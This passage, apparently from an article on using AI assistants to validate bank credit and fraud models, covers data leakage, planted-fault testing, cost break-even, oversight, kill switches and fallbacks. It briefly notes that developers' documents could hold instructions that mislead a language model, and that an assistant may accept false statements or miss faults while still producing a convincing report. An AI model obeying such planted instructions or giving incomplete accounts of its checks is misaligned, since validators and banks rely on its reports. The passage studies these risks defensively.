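One of their examples shows why that matters. On a set of card applications, the agents' model, a published solution using plain logistic regression and a standard automated tool all scored about 99.9%. Results this good should make a credit validator suspicious. Both the outcome and the counts of each applicant's good and bad debts were derived from a payment-status column, so if those counts stayed among the inputs, they revealed much of the outcome. Bad debts may also have been so rare that almost any model would have scored well. The researchers instead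 took the model's stability under stress as a sign that it had captured the patterns in the data.

Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, argues that comparisons with manual work overstate what the AI assistant contributes, because much of the gain comes from ordinary tests that need no language model. The study planted five faults in versions of an artificial scorecard. Ordinary automated tests reported three of them, so a script that only repeated those reports would score three out of five without adding anything. In one of the other two faults, the model predicted 20 defaults for a group of borrowers that had 45, although the developer's note called the model's accuracy acceptable. The ordinary tests caught this fault too once the study added a check for each group.

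No one has yet tested a language model this way, but banks can use the method to decide whether an assistant is worth buying. In one illustration, the assistant costs $100,000 to set up and $100 per validation, and staff time costs $150 an hour. To break even, it would have to save 67 hours per validation over ten validations, or 14 hours per validation over fifty. A small bank that does thirty validations a year would need to save about 23 hours on each to recover its money within a year.

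### Can a validator who cannot check the model check the assistant?

*Bot's job?*, another Risk.net article, reports that some quantitative specialists doubt that AI can validate a bank's models, while supervisors have cautiously welcomed the idea. The doubt is stronger where there is a competence gap, because a validator who does not understand boosted trees seems no better able to judge an AI assistant's report on them than the developers' own report.

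Some of the assistant's output is still easy to check, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. If the assistant reports that loans with terms in multiples of twelve months hardly ever default, the validator can count the defaults in a minute. If it reports that a higher income raises one applicant's risk, the validator can change the income and run the model. If it converts code, the validator can run the old and new versions on 100,000 past applications and compare the results. In each case the assistant supplies the idea, which an inexperienced validator lacks, and the check takes little skill.

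The reply fails when the assistant finds nothing. If it reports no leakage, the model may be sound or the assistant may have missed the leak, and no short calculation can show which. A bank can estimate how often an assistant misses faults by planting some, but this takes many trials. By the same arithmetic as in below-the-line testing, an assistant that catches all of 12 planted faults could still be missing up to 22% of such faults. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 successes in a row. Someone skilled also has to design the faults. False alarms are also a problem, because a validator who cannot tell the 5 correct warnings from the other 16 may dismiss them all.

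An assistant may also accept false statements from the developers' documents. Ahmadi Achachlouei counts this as an error and treats the documents as evidence to test, partly because they could contain instructions that mislead a language model. If developers and validators use the same AI model, they may share its blind spots. Ancira warns against sharing a model and compares it to having one analyst do both jobs.

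An assistant probably makes a validator with some knowledge more competent, because it suggests questions and the answers teach something, but for a validator with very little knowledge it mainly produces a more convincing report. A bank could test which is true of its own staff by using the design of an experiment in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), where machine learning researchers looked for errors in an AI-written paper. One group had AI audit agents, while another had the code and ordinary search tools but no AI.

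### Limits on how banks use models

Some banks accept that validators will miss faults and restrict what a faulty model can do. In the European workshops, the ECB found that none of the 13 banks let a model keep learning after launch. Freezing the model limits damage and also reduces the skill needed to validate it, since the validator examines a model that doesn't change and the report stays relevant until the next refit. But a frozen model adapts more slowly, which does the most harm in fraud detection.

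Banks also keep people involved in larger decisions. Most banks using AI for credit had it support a human decision, and only small retail loans were sometimes approved automatically. This limits the loss on any one loan, but if a bank automatically approves 20,000 loans of £5,000, a leak in the model affects £100 million of lending. Human involvement is not always much of a safeguard either. The ECB noted that in some cases "human in the loop" meant only that somebody would explain the decision if the customer asked.

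Many of the banks ran AI alongside their older credit tools, at least at first. The older tool provides a comparison and can take over if the new model fails. But the ECB found that few banks had explicit fallback procedures for AI used in fraud detection. Risk.net's study of 44 banks, the basis of *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*, also found that many banks do not document failure plans for their most important models.

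US bankers seem uneasy about this as well. The software and information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 banking professionals in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. Of these, 34% chose kill switches, which shut a model down, and another 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, overstates this result, because a bank can be least prepared in an area and still have something in place.

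With tighter monitoring, a bank can see when to use the fallback. The model risk heads at Oliver Wyman's roundtable wanted to track the performance of both the model and the people who work with it, with set triggers for escalation. Complaints may give warning of a failing fraud model within weeks, but a rise in loan defaults may take a year to appear, so for loan models the bank also needs early signs such as missed first payments. Monitoring alone doesn't make validators more competent, but reviewing each alarm with the validators who approved the model would.

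Switching a model off can also do harm. Without a fraud model, a bank must either let every card payment through unchecked or block genuine customers. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told American Banker that banks need gradual controls that first slow the system down, then restrict what it can do, then bring in people, and only then stop it. The bank also has to test its fallback in advance, for example by sending one morning's loan applications through the old scorecard and checking that the answers reach the loan officers.
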